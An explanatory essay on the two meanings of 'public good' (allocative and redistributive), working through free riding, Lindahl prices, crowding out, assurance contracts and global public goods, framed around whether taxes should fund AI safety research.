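# Two Meanings of "Public Good" and the Case for Publicly Funded Research

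## What "public good" can mean

"Public good" is a term from economics that has gained a second meaning in ordinary political speech. A flood siren is a public good in the economic sense because nobody can keep its benefit from those who have not paid. Once a town installs one, every resident hears it, including those who refused to contribute. People also call free school meals a public good, although a school could easily sell them, because they think every child should have them regardless of ability to pay.

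The difference matters most when someone argues that the state should pay for something because it is a public good. That claim is shorthand for two separate arguments. The argument for the siren is that residents who would each gladly pay for a warning may still end up without one, because each can wait for the others to pay. The argument for the meal is that a market would produce plenty of meals and still leave some children hungry. An objection that defeats one of these arguments may not affect the other.

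### Rivalry and excludability

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and nonrival if it does not. It is excludable if a supplier can keep people who have not paid from enjoying it, and nonexcludable if that is not feasible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, Paul Samuelson built the modern theory of public goods on the first property in 1954, and Richard Musgrave introduced the second in 1959. In the entry's examples, Sally cannot eat a grain of rice that Bob has eaten, but his enjoyment of a Bruckner symphony takes nothing from hers. If Bob pays for a streetlight, he cannot stop Sally from walking home by its light.

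The two properties can come apart, so there are four kinds of good.

| | Rival | Nonrival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: a school meal | Club good: a film in a cinema |
| **Nonexcludable** | Common-pool resource: a stock of fish | Public good: a flood siren |

Economists classify the school meal and the siren as opposites. The meal is a purely private good, and it remains one even when it is given away.

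The economist Frances Woolley, in *Why public goods are a pedagogical bad*, explains why it is a mistake to conflate the two properties. A seller cannot turn people away from a nonexcludable good, whereas a seller who can turn people away from a nonrival good should not, at least on grounds of efficiency, because one more user benefits at no extra cost. For example, a half-empty cinema that refuses a teenager with no money wastes a seat. The siren poses a different problem because a private owner could not make its listeners pay.

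Woolley also found that economists disagree about which property makes a good public. One textbook she cites, by Musgrave, Peggy Musgrave and Richard Bird, uses nonrivalry alone, while another, by Richard Tresch, uses nonexcludability alone. Most economists require both. Woolley sides with them because firms often sell nonrival goods reasonably well when they can charge for access, as satellite radio companies do, so nonrivalry alone is a weak reason for the government to intervene.

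A good can also move from one cell to another. Radio broadcasts were nonexcludable until digital technology changed that. Law matters as much as technology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on the economist Harold Demsetz, notes that cars are excludable only because locks are cheap and the police pursue thieves. If a town replaced its siren with text messages to paying subscribers, the same warning would become a club good. Whether something is a public good in this sense therefore depends on the technology and laws in place.

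### Spillovers and efficiency

A spillover, which economists call an externality, is a benefit or harm to people outside the decision that caused it. The textbook definition quoted in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Externalities and Public Goods* counts only direct effects, not those that work through prices. By that definition, smoke that drifts from a bakery into the flat upstairs is a spillover, but a rise in the street's rents caused by the bakery's success is not, even if the neighbours mind it just as much.

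Every public good has spillovers, since whoever pays for one also benefits people who did not. But not everything with spillovers is a public good. A beekeeper's bees pollinate the orchard next door, yet honey is a private good. Much talk about public goods is really about spillovers. In the blog post “Meritocracy” and “public good”, the statistician Thomas Lumley describes the everyday meaning as something that it makes sense for the public to supply collectively, and he thinks an economist would put that in terms of positive externalities. His examples are mass transit, education and libraries, and he cites the first week of the academic year at the University of Auckland to show that all three are rival and excludable.

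Economists judge markets by Pareto efficiency. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no change could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. A change that helps at least one person and hurts nobody is a Pareto improvement. Suppose a siren costs £6,000 and is worth £10 to each of a thousand households. If each pays £6, every household comes out £4 ahead, so buying the siren is a Pareto improvement, and nobody has to decide whose welfare counts for more.

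School meals rarely meet the Pareto standard so easily. If the town pays for them by taxing richer households, some of those households lose, and the standard gives no grounds for preferring the town with the meals to the town without them, or the reverse. An outcome in which one family owns nearly everything can be Pareto efficient, since any transfer from that family would make it worse off. The encyclopedia article *Public Expenditures* rightly calls the approach "inherently useless in dealing with distributional problems". Defending the meals as a matter of fair shares requires a second standard.

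### Allocation and distribution

The economist Richard Musgrave, whose *Theory of Public Finance* appeared in 1959, gave these two standards separate places in public finance. According to Maxime Desmarais-Tremblay (2021), he assigned public spending three functions, often called branches. The state uses allocation to supply public goods that markets fail to supply, and distribution to change how much income different people have. It uses stabilisation to steady the economy as a whole, which has no bearing on the two meanings of "public good".

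The labels "allocative" and "redistributive" follow the first two branches. In the allocative sense, a public good is one, like the siren, whose benefits are nonexcludable and usually nonrival, so markets supply too little of it. In the redistributive sense, a public good is one, like the free meal, that everyone should have access to, with its benefits or costs shared more equally than a market would share them.

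"Allocative" and "redistributive" describe two uses of the phrase, not two schools of economists. A town councillor may use the first sense about flood defences and the second about canteens in the same speech without noticing. The pairing is for convenience, though each word has a history. In *Which Goods Should Be Public?*, a chapter on Econlib, James Buchanan writes of the "allocative norms" that economists worked out for private goods and then extended to public ones. He warns that the resulting theory does not by itself establish who should organise or supply the goods. In *Three Normative Models of the Welfare State*, the philosopher Joseph Heath identifies equality, community and efficiency as three bases for justifying what welfare states do, and uses "redistributive" for one of the three models. A proposal by Inge Kaul and Ronald Mendoza in the P2P Foundation's *Advancing the Concept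 of Public Goods* comes closest to a formal version of the second sense. It treats "public" and "private" as social constructs.

### Meanings that are easy to confuse with these

Many people take "public good" to mean a good that the government provides. *Pedantry does, in fact, matter*, a post from the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, disputes a similar definition, that public goods are things that someone, usually a government, supplies to all members of society without seeking a profit. This definition is about the supplier, while the allocative and redistributive senses are both about the good and the reasons for supplying it. Woolley thinks the confusion comes naturally, because it is easier to see that people aren't charged for a good than to imagine whether they could be excluded from it. Students assume that health care is nonexcludable because it is free to the patient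 in many countries, but a hospital can refuse to perform a coronary bypass.

Her spending figures, from the early 2000s, show how far apart the two categories are. Across 18 member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, defence never accounted for more than 6 per cent of public spending. Social protection, which covers pensions and benefits, made up between 19 per cent in Iceland and 46 per cent in Germany, and health and education made up much of the rest. Governments spend most of their money on things that are not public goods in the allocative sense. Private payments can also fund public goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Ronald Coase, gives the example of British lighthouses, a stock example of a public good, which were often funded by dues that shipowners paid in port.

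Free provision of private goods can still be justified, but on other grounds. *Optimal In-Kind Redistribution* (2024) examines when a government should offer a free version of something that people can also buy. The model gives each consumer a welfare weight, ω, which measures how much a gain to that person counts. If the average weight exceeds a threshold, written $\mathbf{E}[\omega] > \alpha$, the government should offer the free version. If people who are willing to pay less carry higher weights, as the poor would under most ideas of fairness, the free version can be the right choice even below that threshold. The argument depends on who gains, not on whether a supplier could exclude non-payers.

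"The public good", with the definite article, means the common interest, or what is good for a community as a whole. Unlike public goods, it cannot be counted. The economist Geoffrey Hodgson, in *Education is not a public good*, attributes the confusion to the word "good". In economics, "good" is a noun for an item that people possess or trade, as in "goods train", and it implies no approval. Tobacco, heroin and nuclear bombs are all goods in this sense. Some people may also dislike a nonexcludable good. Long and Woolley (2009), in *Global Public Goods*, give the example of a firework display, which also reaches people who dislike loud bangs.

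Speakers benefit from not separating the two meanings. Woolley quotes Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General of the United Nations, who listed secure peace, well-being, social justice and environmental sustainability as "global public goods". The label suggests both that these things are desirable and that the public should help supply them. Long and Woolley object that people who use the phrase this way invoke the authority of economic theory without applying the theory. Their example is health, which looks nonrival in the abstract because one person can be healthy without making anyone else less so. Health care looks rival, because a surgeon cannot operate on two people at once.

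Of these related concepts, merit goods are the hardest to distinguish from the redistributive sense. A merit good is one that the state provides because it judges that people should have it, whatever they would pay. Musgrave coined the term, and according to the encyclopedia article *Merit Goods*, his examples included free school lunches, education, low-cost housing and health care. Desmarais-Tremblay's *A genealogy of the concept of merit wants* quotes Musgrave's reason for public spending on such goods as "to correct individual choice". Musgrave thought that a market could supply them, but that consumers choose to spend their money on something else.

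That is a different reason from fairness, even when both justify providing the same lunch. If a child's well-off parents would rather spend the money on a holiday, someone who cares about fair access has little to complain about, since the family could have bought the lunch, but someone who regards lunch as a merit good still wants the child to eat it. If the town gives poor families cash instead of meals and some of them spend it on shoes, someone concerned only about the income gap could accept that, but a believer in merit goods could not.

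Many economists disliked the idea of merit goods because their welfare economics started from individual preferences, and providing merit goods overrides those preferences. Charles McLure, a former doctoral student of Musgrave's, concluded in 1968 that merit wants might exist but had no place in Musgrave's normative system. The label "redistributive" follows Musgrave's name for the distribution branch, which deals with fair shares, but on Desmarais-Tremblay's account he placed merit wants, such as the school lunch, under allocation, with the wants that nonexcludable goods satisfy.

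### The case of AI safety research

AI safety research aims to reduce the harm that artificial intelligence systems cause by accident, through misuse, or by escaping human control. Alignment research is the part of it that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. People who want governments to fund this work sometimes call it a public good. They may mean that its benefits reach people who did not pay for it, so private funders will fund too little of it, or that everyone is entitled to protection from dangerous AI systems, regardless of ability to pay. The question is which of these claims, if either, justifies paying for the research with taxes.

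## The allocative sense: why markets supply too little

The allocative case for public spending starts from the claim that people who decide separately will buy less of a shared good than they would all like to have. Samuelson made this claim precise in his 1954 paper, which took up just two and a half pages, according to Pickhardt (2009) in *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"*. Samuelson called a nonrival good a "collective consumption good" and traced the theory back to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers of the previous 75 years.

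### Samuelson's condition

Someone buying bread does best to stop when one more loaf is worth only its price to him. Nobody else eats the loaf, so nobody else's benefit matters. One more unit of a shared good benefits every user at once, so the right comparison is between its cost and the sum of what all of them would pay for it. With $n$ users, the condition is

$$MB_1(G) + MB_2(G) + \dots + MB_n(G) = MC(G)$$

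where $G$ is the total amount of the good, $MB_i(G)$ is the most that user $i$ would pay for one more unit, and $MC(G)$ is the cost of that unit. While the left side is larger, some way of splitting the bill for another unit would leave every user better off. Supply below the point where the two sides meet is underprovision.

Suppose ten identical towns lie along a river, and flood-protection work anywhere upstream protects all of them equally. If the towns have already bought G units of this work, each town values one more unit at £(12 − G) million. A unit costs £10 million, and the towns can buy fractions of a unit.

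A town acting alone buys units until 12 − G falls to 10, which happens at 2 units. Once 2 units exist, no town has a reason to buy more, whoever paid for them. Yet another unit would be worth £10 million to each of the ten towns, a total of £100 million, and would cost only £10 million. No town buys it, because nine-tenths of the benefit would go to the others.

If the towns decided together, they would apply Samuelson's condition:

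$$10(12 - G) = 10, \quad \text{so} \quad G = 11.$$

The ten towns' combined gain after costs is £200 million at 2 units and £605 million at 11. G units are worth 12G − G²/2 to each town, in millions of pounds, so the combined gain after costs is 110G − 5G².

The towns can fund the efficient amount, 11 units, if each pays £1 million per unit, which is the value each places on the last unit. The ten payments cover the cost of £10 million per unit, and at that price each town would want 11 units. Economists call such charges Lindahl prices, after the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl. If the towns differed, each would pay a price equal to its own marginal benefit for the same shared quantity, unlike buyers of bread, who all face one price and choose their own quantities.

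### Free riding

Setting Lindahl prices requires knowing what the good is worth to each user, and the users have a reason to lie. Suppose one of the ten towns falsely claims that flood protection is worth nothing to it. The other nine then buy about 10.9 units, the solution to 9(12 − G) = 10. The lying town loses a ninth of a unit of protection and saves £11 million. If every town does the same, nobody buys anything. This is free riding, and it threatens a tax based on people's stated values as much as it threatens a voluntary collection.

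The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a starker case. Bob and Sally would each pay up to 100 for a radio station that costs 150. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If only one pays, that person loses 50 and the other gains 100. Each is better off not paying, whatever the other does, so they end up with no station. The towns at least bought 2 units, because the first units were worth their full cost to a single town. *Concerning Publicized Goods (or, the Promiscuity of the Public Goods Argument)* (Baltzly 2020) cites Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler, who prefer the phrase "easy riding" for such cases because people seldom contribute nothing.

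Economists have designed schemes that remove the incentive to lie about how much a good is worth to you. In the Groves–Clarke mechanism, each person bids the good's value to them minus their share of the cost, and the project goes ahead if the bids sum to at least zero. Each person then receives a side payment equal to the sum of everyone else's bids, or pays a tax if that sum is negative. Suppose Bob would pay only 51 for the station and he and Sally would split the cost evenly. His honest bid is −24 and hers is 25, so the station goes ahead. Bob receives 25 and Sally pays 24, which leaves each of them 1 ahead. Neither could do better by lying, since a person's own bid affects only whether the project happens. But the side payments can be very expensive. With the original values, both would bid 25 and the organiser would owe them a total of 50 on top of the cost of the station.

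In 1977, the economist Leif Johansen questioned whether free riding was so severe a problem. He argued that there was little evidence that people systematically misstate their preferences in elections, and that societies produce far more public goods than the theory of free riding suggests. His second point is weaker than it looks, because much of that supply comes from governments that collect compulsory taxes. The useful question is how far voluntary supply falls short, and under what conditions.

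### What changes the size of the gap

David Hume observed in 1739 that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, because each knows that the project fails if he does not do his part. He added that a thousand people cannot reach such an agreement, because each looks for an excuse to leave the burden to the rest (quoted in Anomaly, 2015, *Public goods and government action*).

In the 1960s the economist Mancur Olson built a theory of collective action around this observation, and the river towns illustrate part of it. With $n$ towns the efficient amount is 12 − 10/n units, which is 7 for two towns, 11 for ten and 11.9 for a hundred, while voluntary supply stays at 2. The shortfall barely widens after the first few towns, but the welfare loss keeps growing because each missing unit would have benefited more people. The loss is £405 million with ten towns and about £4.9 billion with a hundred.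 Larger groups also find it harder to negotiate and to notice who has not paid.

Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from the good to supply it alone. If a city that values each unit five times as highly as a town does replaces one of the ten towns, it buys until 5(12 − G) equals 10, which happens at 10 units. The efficient amount is now about 11.3, so most of the gap has closed, and the nine small towns have paid nothing. A public good with one very large beneficiary may therefore need little help from the state, although the beneficiary may think the arrangement unfair.

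Olson argued that when a group has no such member, a large organisation that cannot compel people to join must offer private benefits alongside the collective one. It can withhold the private benefits from people who don't join. A trade union, for example, might sell its members cheap insurance while it bargains for everyone in the trade.

Supply also depends on how contributions combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three cases in 1983. In the river example, the level of protection depends on the total the towns buy, so a pound spent by any town contributes equally.

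The level of a public good sometimes depends on the weakest contribution. In Hirshleifer's example, each resident of an island maintains a stretch of the sea wall, and everyone's safety depends on the lowest stretch. Suppose the values are the same as before and raising the whole wall by one unit costs each of ten residents £1 million. If the other nine build to 11, the tenth will want to do the same, since 12 − 11 equals his cost of 1, and a lower stretch would flood his own land as well as theirs. But if one neighbour stops at 4, nobody gains by building higher than 4. Any common height from 0 to 11 can therefore persist, so the residents need to trust one another to build high.

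In the remaining case, only the best contribution counts. If ten laboratories race to find one formula, the nine that fail add nothing to the successful one's result. With the same values and a cost of £10 million per unit, one party again buys 2 units, although 11 would be efficient. If a second party also buys 2 units, it adds nothing and wastes £20 million. Adding contributors does not by itself fix the undersupply, and the group does better to pool its money behind whoever is most likely to succeed.

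### How public money can displace private money

If the state pays for a shared good, people who were already paying for it may pay less. Suppose the government taxes each river town £1 million and buys 1 unit of protection. The towns still want 2 units in total at the going price, so they cut their own purchases from 2 to 1. Total supply does not change, and the public money has crowded out an equal amount of private money.

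Peter Warr published a general version of this result in 1983, and Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian extended it in 1986 in *On the private provision of public goods*. They treated giving as a game in which each person takes everyone else's gifts as fixed. Their central finding was that a small redistribution of wealth among people who already contribute leaves the total supply of the public good unchanged.

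Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, give a short proof. A contributor with wealth $w_i$, who sees others give $G_{-i}$, in effect has $w_i + G_{-i}$ to divide between private spending and the shared good. Call the total supply this person wants $f_i(w_i + G_{-i})$, and assume it rises with the amount available. In equilibrium every contributor wants the same total $G$, so

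$$w_i + G_{-i} = f_i^{-1}(G).$$

Adding this up over the $k$ contributors gives

$$W + (k-1)G = \sum_i f_i^{-1}(G),$$

where $W$ is their combined wealth. Only the combined wealth appears in the equation, so moving money from one contributor to another cannot change $G$. The person who gains £1 gives £1 more, and the person who loses £1 gives £1 less.

Taxation works in the same way if it falls on people who already give. According to Andreoni and Kanbur's *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (2007), if the state pays for the good with a lump-sum tax, which charges each giver a fixed sum, private gifts fall by as much as the tax raises. This holds only if each giver's tax is small enough to be offset by a smaller gift. Faias and colleagues stress that the result also fails when a transfer involves people who give nothing, or turns a giver into a non-giver. They cite a case in which taking £1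 from each of two non-givers and handing £2 to a giver leaves all three better off, because the giver spends part of the money on the shared good.

The state can displace only what private buyers were already supplying. If the government bought all 11 units for the river towns, it would displace their 2 units and still add 9. Even complete crowding out is therefore a weak objection to public spending when private supply is tiny, though it becomes a strong one as private supply approaches the efficient amount.

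In theory, subsidies can get around the problem because, unlike lump-sum payments, they change the price of giving. Varian showed in 1994 that two contributors can reach the Lindahl outcome if each subsidises the other's purchases at the right rate. For the river towns, a subsidy of £9 million per unit would cut a buyer's price to £1 million, at which any single town would want 11 units.

The key assumption is about donors' motives. NBER's *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* describes a donor who cares only about private consumption and the charity's capacity to spend, and does not mind whether he gives the money or pays it in tax. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that this model fails to describe real charity, because it implies that the share of people who give shrinks to zero as the economy grows, whereas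 real charities have many donors. He concluded that people must have other motives for giving, and later called one of them "warm glow", the satisfaction of having given.

He then tested crowding out in a laboratory in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* (1993). Economics students played in groups of three, and each had seven tokens. Each player earned the most by contributing three tokens if the others did the same, but the group earned the most if each contributed six. In the taxed version, two of each player's tokens went to the group automatically. If crowding out were complete, total contributions, including the tax, would have been the same in both versions. They were 0.57 tokens per player higher with the tax, so players had offset 71.5 per cent of it. In the final round of each four-round game, the figure rose to 84 per cent.

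Andreoni designed the experiment to favour complete crowding out, with no cause or charity for players to like or dislike, so the shortfall is evidence for warm glow or something similar. But the averages may understate crowding out, because taxed players could not give less than two tokens even if they wanted to.

Outside the laboratory, estimates vary widely. Andreoni's survey of earlier work on American donations lists crowding out of 5, 13 and 28 per cent. A study of more than 8,000 charities, reported by Pro Bono Australia, found that a grant of $1,000 reduced giving by $727, mainly because the charities cut back on fundraising. In the theory, by contrast, giving falls because donors subtract their taxes from their gifts. The researchers suggested requiring charities to match part of a grant with new donations.

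Meta-analyses do not settle whether government funding crowds out private donations. *Government support and charitable donations* finds that about two-thirds of earlier estimates show crowding out and the rest show the reverse, with the results depending heavily on method. *The Philanthropic Consequence of Government Grants to Nonprofit Organizations* pooled 637 estimates from 60 studies and found a correlation of only about 0.01 to 0.06 between grants and donations. But an average near zero can hide large effects in opposite directions. Using Dutch data from 2002 to 2014, *Heterogeneity in crowding out* finds that public funding displaced donations to social services, health and nature, but not in every field. It also finds that media coverage often failed to reflect real changes in funding, and donors are unlikely to offset a grant they don't know about. A crowding-out estimate for one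 kind of good therefore shouldn't be applied to another without checking who gives and why.

### What people do in experiments

Economists have tested free riding in hundreds of laboratory games. In a typical version described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ten students each receive €10 and secretly put any part of it into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among all ten, so each player gets back only 20 cents for every euro they contribute. If everyone contributes everything, each goes home with €20, but a single player who holds back while the rest contribute goes home with €28. If all ten hold back in order to earn more, each keeps €10.

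Real players fall between these extremes. John Ledyard's 1995 review, on which the encyclopedia relies, found that total contributions are usually between 40 and 60 per cent of the amount that would be best for the group. In games with several rounds, contributions start at about that level and then decline, but not to zero. Players contribute more when they can talk face to face.

One explanation for the decline is that players gradually learn that they earn more by giving less. Another is that many people are conditional cooperators, who give if others do. They start out generous, see that some players are giving little, and cut back. Later experiments support the second explanation. It also fits Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter's finding, around 2000, that contributions hold up when players can pay to fine those who give little, since fines let conditional cooperators respond to free riders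 without cutting their own contributions.

Some results in Ledyard's review and later work are hard for simple theories to explain. When a project needs a minimum total to go ahead, a higher minimum draws larger contributions but makes success less likely. Larger groups sometimes give more, which is hard to reconcile with Olson's theory. Field evidence also suggests that people are influenced by what others give. Listeners to an American public radio station pledged more after hearing that another donor had made a large contribution.

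These games count against the prediction that people will supply nothing, but they support the claim that people will supply too little. People may also contribute more in these games than they would to a public good such as a national flood defence, because the players know exactly what the good is worth, sit in the same room, and risk only a few euros that the experimenter has just given them.

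### The argument for taxation

John Stuart Mill argued in 1848 that nobody would build a lighthouse out of self-interest without money from a compulsory levy, because nobody can make passing ships pay a toll for using it. Many economists since have treated free riding as a reason for the state to intervene. Baltzly complains that few of them spell out the argument, and that most rely on some version of the slogan that governments must supply public goods because markets won't.

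A complete version needs four premises:

1. The good is nonexcludable.
2. Voluntary supply falls well short of the efficient amount.
3. The state can do better at an acceptable cost.
4. The state may compel people to pay, including those who do not want the good.

Each of these can fail on its own. A nonexcludable good may attract plenty of volunteers, officials who try to fix a real shortage may make it worse, and a successful project may still wrong someone who has to pay for it.

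### Exclusion and the lighthouse

Ronald Coase challenged Mill's lighthouse example in 1974. Shipowners funded many British lighthouses through port dues, which they paid for each voyage and which rose with a ship's tonnage. Although nobody could withhold the light from a ship at sea, a port could turn away a ship that had not paid. The lighthouse keepers had in effect tied a public good, the light, to a private one, a berth in the harbour.

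The legal scholar David Van Zandt and others have replied that the arrangement was less private than it sounds. The Crown granted the right to collect the dues and helped to enforce payment. A shipowner who had to pay them before using any port was in much the same position as a taxpayer. The lighthouse is therefore good evidence that users can fund a public good without a general tax, but not that they can do so without the state.

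Other ties between public and private goods need less government help. A shopping centre offers free parking and recovers the cost from what its shops sell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a rival can open next door without a car park, let its customers use the existing one, and charge lower prices. The first owner can prevent this by buying the surrounding land before opening, which Harold Demsetz called "extending the role of the firm". This works when the people who benefit are few and nearby and their property is for sale, but no company could buy the property of everyone who benefits from cleaner air.

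Demsetz also argued, in 1970, that private firms could supply nonrival goods efficiently if they could exclude people who did not pay and charge different customers different prices. If he is right, the argument for taxation depends mostly on nonexcludability. Nonexcludability is also the property most likely to change. Tyler Cowen credits Boudewijn Bouckaert with suggesting that a good may be public because the state supplies it, since nobody invests in ways to charge for something the government gives away.

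Sometimes an existing policy creates the shared benefit, as in Anomaly's example of compulsory car insurance. Once all drivers share the cost of thefts, a driver who buys a better lock saves everyone in the pool money, so good locks become public goods, as does careful driving. The state could subsidise locks, but it could also let insurers charge careless drivers more. Before taxing people to supply such a good, a government should ask whether it could change the rule that made the good public.

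### Whether volunteers fall short

Critics of the second premise have collected cases in which private parties supplied public goods. A 1992 book edited by Cowen covers contracts between beekeepers and apple growers in Washington State, private fire protection, the conservation of species in the Cayman Islands, and British schooling before large state subsidies. Anomaly adds the Nature Conservancy, a charity that buys land to protect forests and animals.

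Such cases show that markets can supply public goods, but not that they supply enough of them, which is the claim that matters. The river towns also supplied some flood protection, and they were still 9 units short.

Assurance contracts are a more serious challenge, because they change the incentives. The philosopher David Schmidtz has argued that some people don't contribute because they hope to benefit without paying, while others would gladly pay but fear that too few people will join them and their money will be wasted. An assurance contract removes that fear by collecting the money only if enough people sign.

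A contract can also stop free riding if it takes effect only when everyone signs. Suppose the ten towns draw up such a contract, under which each pays £11 million toward 11 units. If all ten sign, each town gains £60.5 million after paying its share. If one town refuses, the contract is void, and even if the others then buy 2 units at their own expense, the town that refused gains only £22 million. So every town signs. If nine signatures were enough, however, each town would want the other nine to sign so that it could benefit without paying.

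Requiring everyone to sign is practical for ten towns but impractical for ten million people, because a single refusal would stop the project. The economist Alex Tabarrok, whose work Baltzly (2024) mentions in *Two (Lay) Dogmas on Externalities*, has proposed "dominant assurance contracts", in which the organiser pays a bonus to those who signed if the project fails to attract enough support. The bonus gives even people who expect failure a reason to sign, but the organiser still needs a way to find out what millions of people would pay. Anomaly thinks assurance contracts can work reasonably well for local goods but are unlikely to produce global goods or goods that mainly benefit future generations. His view seems right, since people who are not yet born cannot sign a contract.

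### Whether the state does better

A failure of markets does not imply that governments would succeed. The economist Randall Holcombe has argued that public goods theory serves as propaganda for the state because it suggests that they would. Anomaly replies that the theory's pioneers did not assume this. Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing harmful spillovers, warned that public authorities are "liable alike to ignorance, to sectional pressure and to personal corruption". Samuelson claimed only that free markets could not be relied on to reach the best outcome. Varian has said that the standard theory does not address whether any other mechanism would improve on the market.

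Ignorance is the hardest of Pigou's three problems to solve, because a public good has no market price to show what people would pay. Governments sometimes use surveys instead. In one American survey about three wilderness areas, some respondents said they would pay more to preserve the areas one at a time than to preserve all three together. Answers also change with the order of the questions, and respondents may name a generous sum because they will not have to pay it.

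Politicians also have their own incentives. A member of Congress who obtains a federally funded bridge for his district pleases local voters, who bear only a fraction of the cost. If every member does this, the country pays for many bridges that are not worth building. Anomaly's rule of thumb is that markets produce too little of a public good and governments too much. Relying on voters to correct this is difficult because a well-informed electorate is itself a public good. Studying public policy takes effort and the benefits are shared by everyone, so each voter is tempted to leave the studying to others.

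None of this proves that the state will do worse than the market, because the comparison depends on the size of the original gap. For the river towns, private supply of 2 units yields a combined gain of £200 million. A government would have to overshoot to 20 units before it did as badly. Even if waste doubled the cost of each unit to £20 million, the government could buy 10 units for a gain of £500 million. When the gap is small, as with the large city, the same waste would leave the towns worse off than if the state had done nothing. The third premise therefore needs at least rough estimates for each good.

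### Compelling people who do not want the good

Schmidtz observes that the public goods argument appeals to many philosophers because it rests on so few moral assumptions. If a tax gives each person something he values more than the money, it is hard to see who could complain. Schmidtz calls such a tax paternalistic, but Anomaly prefers Gerald Dworkin's definition, on which paternalism means overriding a person's judgement about his own affairs. On that definition, a law that makes everyone contribute to a goal they all share is not paternalistic.

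Few real projects benefit everyone. A park is a nuisance to someone with a pollen allergy, and saving African lions from extinction is bad for people who live among them. Nobody can opt out of a nonexcludable good once it exists. People who dislike it or do not want it must live with it and pay for it.

Suppose that one of the ten river towns stands on a hill and gains nothing from flood protection. The efficient amount falls to about 10.9 units. If all ten towns pay equal shares, the hill town loses £10.9 million, while each of the others gains about £60 million. The other towns could easily compensate it, so economists would call the change a Kaldor–Hicks improvement. The test requires only that compensation be possible, so the hill town may still end up worse off.

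Exempting the hill town, as Lindahl prices would, is the natural remedy, but it is hard to apply because the town that lied about its values earlier made the same claim falsely. A government can easily verify that a town is on a hill, but not that a pacifist sincerely objects to an army. If it exempts everyone who claims not to want a good, it invites free riding, and if it exempts nobody, it will sometimes take money from people who honestly object. Some theorists, including Knut Wicksell and John Rawls, have tried to solve this by requiring unanimous or nearly unanimous consent.

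This premise is therefore a moral judgement that no calculation of efficiency can replace. It is easiest to accept when nearly everyone benefits, the charge on each person is small, and the losers either receive compensation or gain from other projects the same system funds.

### Does the argument license too much?

Baltzly objects that the public goods argument is "promiscuous" because it would justify far more state activity than its supporters want. A lilac scent spread over a city would be nonexcludable, and markets would undersupply it. The same is true of a free Nazi museum in Tel Aviv, an example he borrows from Anomaly. If nonexcludability and market failure were enough to justify state provision, the state should provide both.

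The usual reply is to require that a good's benefits exceed its costs. Baltzly thinks this works for goods such as clean air but fails once people notice how easily they can create new public goods. Wireless internet access is a private good, but "guaranteed universal access to wireless internet" is nonexcludable by definition because the guarantee covers everyone. He calls such goods "publicized goods" and includes public parks and the social safety net among them. People could convert almost any private good this way, including products nobody has invented yet. Baltzly argues that a government that promised to supply every worthwhile public good could never finish weighing the costs and benefits of each.

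That objection is powerful against using the argument as a complete theory of what the state should do, but much weaker against a case for one particular good. Baltzly himself accepts that cost–benefit analysis may be sensible for a single proposal. A town council deciding whether to buy a flood siren need not first evaluate everything else it might guarantee to its residents.

The objection does shift the burden of proof. Anomaly lists seven questions governments should ask about any public good, including whether informed people would want it, whether its costs and benefits are shared fairly, and whether private suppliers could do the job more efficiently. Baltzly concludes that nonexcludability makes a good eligible for state provision but creates no presumption that the state should provide it. Someone who wants taxpayers to fund a public good must still estimate how much of it people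 would supply anyway, explain why officials would do better, and justify the charge to those who would rather not pay.

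## The redistributive sense: goods that everyone should have

Many people call schooling, health care and clean water public goods, even though schools, hospitals and water companies can refuse to serve people. A policy brief from Demos, a progressive American think tank, also includes housing, care and rubbish collection. Writers who defend this usage agree that the textbook definition is too narrow, but they disagree about what should replace it, who should supply such goods and whether taxes should pay for them.

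### Goods that policy makes public

Inge Kaul and Ronald Mendoza proposed a wider definition in a 2003 volume on public goods that cross national borders. The editors' overview of that volume, *How to Improve the Provision of Global Public Goods* (Kaul, Conceição and colleagues), describes the definition's two levels. A good has a special potential for being public if its benefits are nonexcludable, nonrival or both. A good is "de facto public" if it is nonexclusive and available for all to consume. A good is nonexclusive if nobody keeps people out, even if somebody could.

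Pythagoras's theorem passes both tests. A patented manufacturing process could be public, because one firm's use of it takes nothing from another's, but the patent stops it from being public in fact. The editors call basic education essentially private, since a school place is rival and excludable, but many governments make it public in fact by supplying so many places that children need not compete for them. Most also make attendance compulsory, partly because one person's schooling benefits other people.

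A good can therefore become public without changing in any other way. For example, a museum becomes de facto public when it drops its entry charge. A public good also need not be desirable. Kaul and Mendoza's public domain includes crime, noise and computer viruses, which affect everyone even though people could shield themselves from some of them with enough effort.

Their definition of a global public good is much more demanding, because the good's benefits must extend to all countries, people and generations. The editors mention a looser definition from a 1999 book, under which a good must only benefit more than one group of countries and not discriminate against any population group or generation.

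Kaul and Mendoza's argument does not imply that the state must provide these goods. The editors call that idea a misconception and point out that many public goods now depend on private as well as public spending. A government might spend as much as its voters want and still leave a good badly undersupplied, or spend too much if private money was already sufficient. The case for higher taxes therefore depends on how far supply falls short and what it would cost to close the gap. One estimate in the volume puts the annual cost of Africa's excess burden of communicable disease at $1,138 billion, and that of measures that would significantly reduce it at $93 billion. The editors describe such comparisons as preliminary.

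A good may be open to everyone even though few people chose it and some benefit from it far more than others. Kaul and Mendoza devised a "triangle of publicness" to show this. The vertical axis measures publicness in consumption, the left side of the base measures publicness in decision-making, and the right side measures how fairly people share the benefits.

Suppose a town's flood siren reaches every household, but a committee of harbour owners controls it and sounds it only when the docks are at risk. The siren would score high on consumption and low on decision-making and distribution. Kaul and colleagues think global public goods typically have part of this problem, because they affect everyone but few people help choose them.

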